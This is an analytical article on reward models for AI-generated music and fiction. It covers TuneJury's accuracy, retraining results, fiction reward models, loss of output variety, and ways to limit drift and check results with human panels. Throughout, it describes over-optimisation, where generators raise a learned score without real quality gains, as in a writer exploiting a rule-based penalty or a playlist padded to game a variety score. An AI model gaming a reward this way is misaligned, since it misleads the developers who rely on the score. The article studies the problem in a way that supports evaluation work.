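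This is over-optimisation, which means raising a score so far that it no longer reflects the quality it was meant to measure. A milder version occurs even without such a flaw. If quality and the model's random errors vary equally and follow bell-shaped distributions, the best-scoring of 32 playlists is on average only half as good as its score suggests, though still better than a random pick. Training is riskier than selection because it changes the generator, which may start to produce the flaw more often or make playlists unlike any that people have rated.

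### A score for generated music

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built *TuneJury*, a reward model for music that AI systems generate from written requests. Four of the researchers had also worked on Music Arena. TuneJury feeds the output of existing audio and text models into a small network that produces one score. They trained the network with the pairwise loss on 17,554 human-rated pairs from four public collections. About 71% of the pairs came from AIME, a collection of crowdworkers' comparisons.

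On 2,035 held-out pairs, TuneJury picked the preferred clip 71% of the time. Its accuracy was 67% on AIME but 91% on SongEval, where the researchers had built pairs from professional musicians' ratings and kept only those whose ratings differed by at least half a point. Without the easier SongEval pairs, overall accuracy would be about 68%. The gap between TuneJury's scores for two clips is a good guide to how reliable its pick is. Accuracy was 46%, no better than guessing, for gaps of up to 0.13, and 97% for gaps above 2.64.

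These test pairs came from the same collections as the training pairs. On Music Arena votes from February and March 2026, after the training data ended, accuracy fell to about 54%. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to new generators that sound different and partly to closer contests. Correcting each new system's scores with about 100 new votes raised accuracy by 5 points. A generator retrained to raise the score may also sound different from anything in the training data, which could make the score less accurate for its output.

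### What 30 pairs can show

Two of the researchers judged 30 Music Arena pairs without seeing the votes. One matched the recorded vote on 19 pairs (63%) and the other on 21 (70%). They agreed with each other on 26 (87%). TuneJury matched 72% of the votes in the full set of 1,340 pairs.

TuneJury may therefore predict a vote about as well as these two listeners, but the listeners' figures have margins of error of about 17 points. The check is even less informative about the ceiling. By the earlier formula, agreement of 67% implies a ceiling of about 79%, and agreement of 87% implies about 93%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that 30 pairs are too few for a precise estimate.

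If everyone chose one of the two clips, both researchers matched the vote on 18 pairs, both contradicted it on eight, and they disagreed with each other on four. The voter thus disagreed with both researchers on eight of the 12 pairs that were not unanimous. If the voter were a third listener like the researchers, eight or more such disagreements would occur only about one time in 50. The votes probably contain more noise than the researchers' judgments or reflect a different taste, since two colleagues who build music models may listen for the same things. Asking the original voters to judge the pairs again would help distinguish these explanations.

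### Three ways to raise the score

Kim and colleagues used TuneJury to improve instrumental music in three ways, then compared the results with a reference collection of 706 human-made tracks.

The simplest way to raise the score was to generate several clips and keep the one that scored highest. Four generators each produced up to 32 clips for each of 100 requests. For the generator MusicGen-large, the average score of the selected clips rose from 0.39 with one clip per request to 1.37 with 32. This increase proves little by itself, because adding clips cannot lower the highest score. Of three measures of the selected clips' distance from the reference collection, one rose by about a fifth, one barely changed and one fell slightly, so it is unclear whether the selection caused any drift.

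They also adjusted the random noise from which some generators build a clip, without changing the generator itself. For each clip, they calculated how to change the noise to raise the score, changed it slightly and generated the clip again, five times in all.

Finally, the researchers had a small generator, FluxAudio-S, make nine clips for each of the 100 requests, then retrained it on the 90 highest-scoring of those 900 clips. They tried three learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the generator.

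| Method | Reward | Distance from reference music | Match with the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting noise, TangoFlux | −0.98 to 0.58 | 4.26 to 2.05 | 0.150 to 0.193 |
| Adjusting noise, SAO-small | 0.16 to 0.40 | 1.07 to 1.57 | 0.196 to 0.189 |
| Retraining, low rate | −0.26 to −0.10 | 1.76 to 2.05 | 0.092 to 0.111 |
| Retraining, middle rate | −0.26 to 0.11 | 1.76 to 2.04 | 0.092 to 0.120 |
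| Retraining, high rate | −0.26 to 0.15 | 1.76 to 2.43 | 0.092 to 0.116 |

TangoFlux started with a low reward and improved on all three measures. SAO-small started with a higher reward and gained less, and its music moved away from the reference collection and matched the requests slightly less well. This looks like over-optimisation, though the SAO-small test used only 30 requests. The researchers also warn that a different software version could reverse the change in distance from the reference collection.

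Retraining raised the reward at all three rates while the music drifted from the reference collection. The high rate gained only 0.05 more reward than the middle rate but caused more than twice the drift. When the researchers repeated the whole process at the low rate, the average reward fell to −0.22 after the second round and −0.43 after the third, which was lower than before any retraining. This was a different failure from over-optimisation because the score fell too. The researchers attribute it to each round training on clips from an already narrower generator.

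### The missing listening test

Kim and colleagues collected no new human judgments for any of these uses, so it is unknown whether listeners would prefer the higher-scoring clips. The drift away from the reference collection doesn't show that the music got worse, since listeners might like the new clips better than music closer to it. The distance and request-matching measures are weak substitutes for a listening test because they use the same audio models that supply TuneJury's input, so they may miss the same faults as TuneJury.

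The researchers argue that TuneJury captures a real preference because the reward rose and the music drifted. But both could also happen if a generator were trained to raise a score that measured only loudness. A change in style could also explain the higher reward. In one collection of human-made music, TuneJury scored happy, folk and jazz tracks about two points higher than industrial and experimental ones. The largest gain from retraining was 0.42, so a modest shift towards high-scoring styles could account for much of that gain.

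A basic listening test would play people two clips for each of the 100 requests, one from before retraining and one from after, in random order and without labels. With one judgment per request, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a strong preference. The researchers retrained and tested the generator on the same 100 requests, so a better test would use new ones.

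### Training writers with AI judges

Experiments with fiction have come closer to testing whether people like the results. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that reads two continuations of a story, writes an analysis and picks the better one. It agreed with professional screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 pairs, compared with 54.1% for an ordinary reward model and 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.

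They then used the reward model to train a writing model. For each story, the writing model produced several continuations, and the reward model compared each one with another chosen at random from the same group. A continuation received +1 if the reward model preferred it and −1 if not, and training made the preferred kinds of continuation more likely.

Human annotators compared the results on 300 new prompts. They preferred the trained writer to its earlier version 72% of the time and the earlier version 18%; the rest were ties. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the trained writer won 59% to 25%. It also won 63% of comparisons with a writer trained the same way with the weaker, ordinary reward model. This suggests that a reward model that agrees better with experts can also produce a better writer.

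The annotators' verdicts are better evidence than a rise in the reward because they came from people, not the reward model. But Li and colleagues do not say who the annotators were, how many took part or whether they knew which system had written each story. If the annotators were the screenwriters who had labelled the training data, the result may reflect that group's taste. The source of those labels is also unclear. According to the main text, screenwriters labelled over 4,000 pairs, but according to an appendix, the preference data came from AI models.

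*UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained writing models for both long texts and short greetings. The reward model compares two texts using criteria that another model writes for each request. A text earns 2 points if it beats another of the writer's six attempts and loses 2 if it doesn't. It also loses 5 points if the writer plans a short text or fails to plan a long one, and up to 5 for being the wrong length. The penalty for breaking one of these rules can exceed the 4-point difference between winning and losing, so the writer can raise its reward considerably without writing better prose.

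The largest writer's score on WritingBench, which covers many kinds of long text, rose from 77.1 to 82.4 out of 100. The share of its greetings rated excellent rose from 68% to 94%. AI judges scored both tests, and Wei and colleagues report no human panel. The WritingBench judge was separate from the reward model, but both used AI-written criteria for each request, so they could favour similar texts. The greetings test was less independent, because it used the same dataset that helped train the reward model. These results are therefore much weaker evidence of better writing than the human comparisons by Li and colleagues.

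### Loss of variety

A writer can win such comparisons while its stories become more alike. Li and colleagues did not measure how varied their trained writer's stories were. The writers trained by Wei and colleagues chose words more predictably as training went on. This may mean that their texts vary less from one another, but a writer can also choose words predictably in stories with very different plots.

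Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured variety more directly. They gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 leading models and collected 50 answers per model to each request. They then used a language model to calculate how similar the answers were, with 1 meaning identical. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company produced the same motto word for word.

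These numbers are hard to interpret without a good baseline. Jiang and colleagues used the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which was only 0.1 to 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". Their similarity was typically about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models did repeat ideas, but less than the original baseline suggested.

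The repetition can still be strong for some requests. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, about 80% of the answers mentioned a river. People often use that metaphor too, and neither study established how varied human answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from crowdworkers but suspected that AI had written most of them.

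Neither study isolates the effect of training on taste scores, because both tested finished models. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which training a model after its initial learning from text improved its main score but reduced variety.

Reward models may contribute to this by favouring one of several equally good answers. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 people to compare each of 500 pairs of answers. One reward model's scores correlated at 0.40 with people's average preferences across all pairs, but at only 0.17 on the most disputed 65%. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because average preferences vary less among disputed pairs, so noise makes up more of the variation. Comparing the average preferences of two halves of the 25 people would show how high the correlation could be. But even when people like two answers equally, a reward model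 will usually score one higher, and training then makes that answer more common.

### Rewarding variety

The easiest remedy is to change the request. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. Among answers with an identifiable idea, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and nobody judged whether the new metaphors were good.

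Developers can also reward variety during training. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) groups answers by meaning and multiplies each answer's quality score by a variety score, which measures how much it differs from the others. For example, a common answer with a quality of 0.9 and a variety of 0.2 gets 0.18, while a less polished but unusual answer with scores of 0.7 and 0.8 gets 0.56. The method preserved the original model's variety and improved its results on creative-writing tests. This is better evidence than a change in wording alone, but a variety score can also be over-optimised, for instance if an agent adds one strange song to each playlist to raise it.

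Other methods try to draw variety from a different source. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) first trains a model on a varied collection of creative writing, then rewards it for producing different stories that still follow the request. *Creative Priming* (2026) leaves the writing model unchanged and trains a second model to supply a text that steers it. This protects the writing model's existing abilities, though the second model could still learn to supply the same few texts.

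### Limiting drift and checking with people

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when training moves a model away from its original behaviour. Wei and colleagues gave this penalty a weight of only 0.001, and the measured change levelled off at about 0.013. The amount subtracted was therefore about 0.00001, while typical differences in reward are around 1, so the penalty probably had little effect. A stronger penalty might have prevented harmful changes, but it could also block useful ones. TangoFlux, for example, had to change its output considerably to get closer to the reference music.

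The TuneJury results somewhat support gentler training, since the middle learning rate gained most of the reward with much less drift than the high rate. Kim and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, adding outside music to the retraining set or rejecting clips that raise the distance from the reference collection. A strict limit on distance would penalise good music in a style the reference collection lacks.

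A different scorer can reveal gains that exist only on the training score. Kim and colleagues found that TuneJury's own reward kept rising as they selected from more clips. In *CMI-RewardBench*, other models scored the selected clips, and the gains levelled off. The two experiments used different generators, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A second scorer is less useful if it shares the first one's training data or inputs. *CREward* (Han, Mahdavi-Amiri and colleagues, 2025) describes a creativity score for images that was trained on preferences from the AI model Gemma 3 and uses that model's image encoder. Its rankings correlated at 0.61 with the average ranking by five people with design training. Gemma 3 would still be a poor independent check on images made to raise this score, because it could make the same mistakes.

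The most reliable check is a panel of people whose judgments are not used in training. They could compare versions of the system saved at several stages, and the developer could stop training when the panel no longer prefers later versions, even if the score is still rising. With 300 comparisons per stage, as in the test by Li and colleagues, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. Choosing a version by the panel's votes makes those votes a target too, so a new panel should judge the chosen version.

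To assess variety, the panel also needs to judge several outputs together. Curators might prefer a retrained agent's playlist every time they compare it with one from the old agent. They might not notice that the retrained agent starts every dinner playlist with the same song until they hear ten of them.
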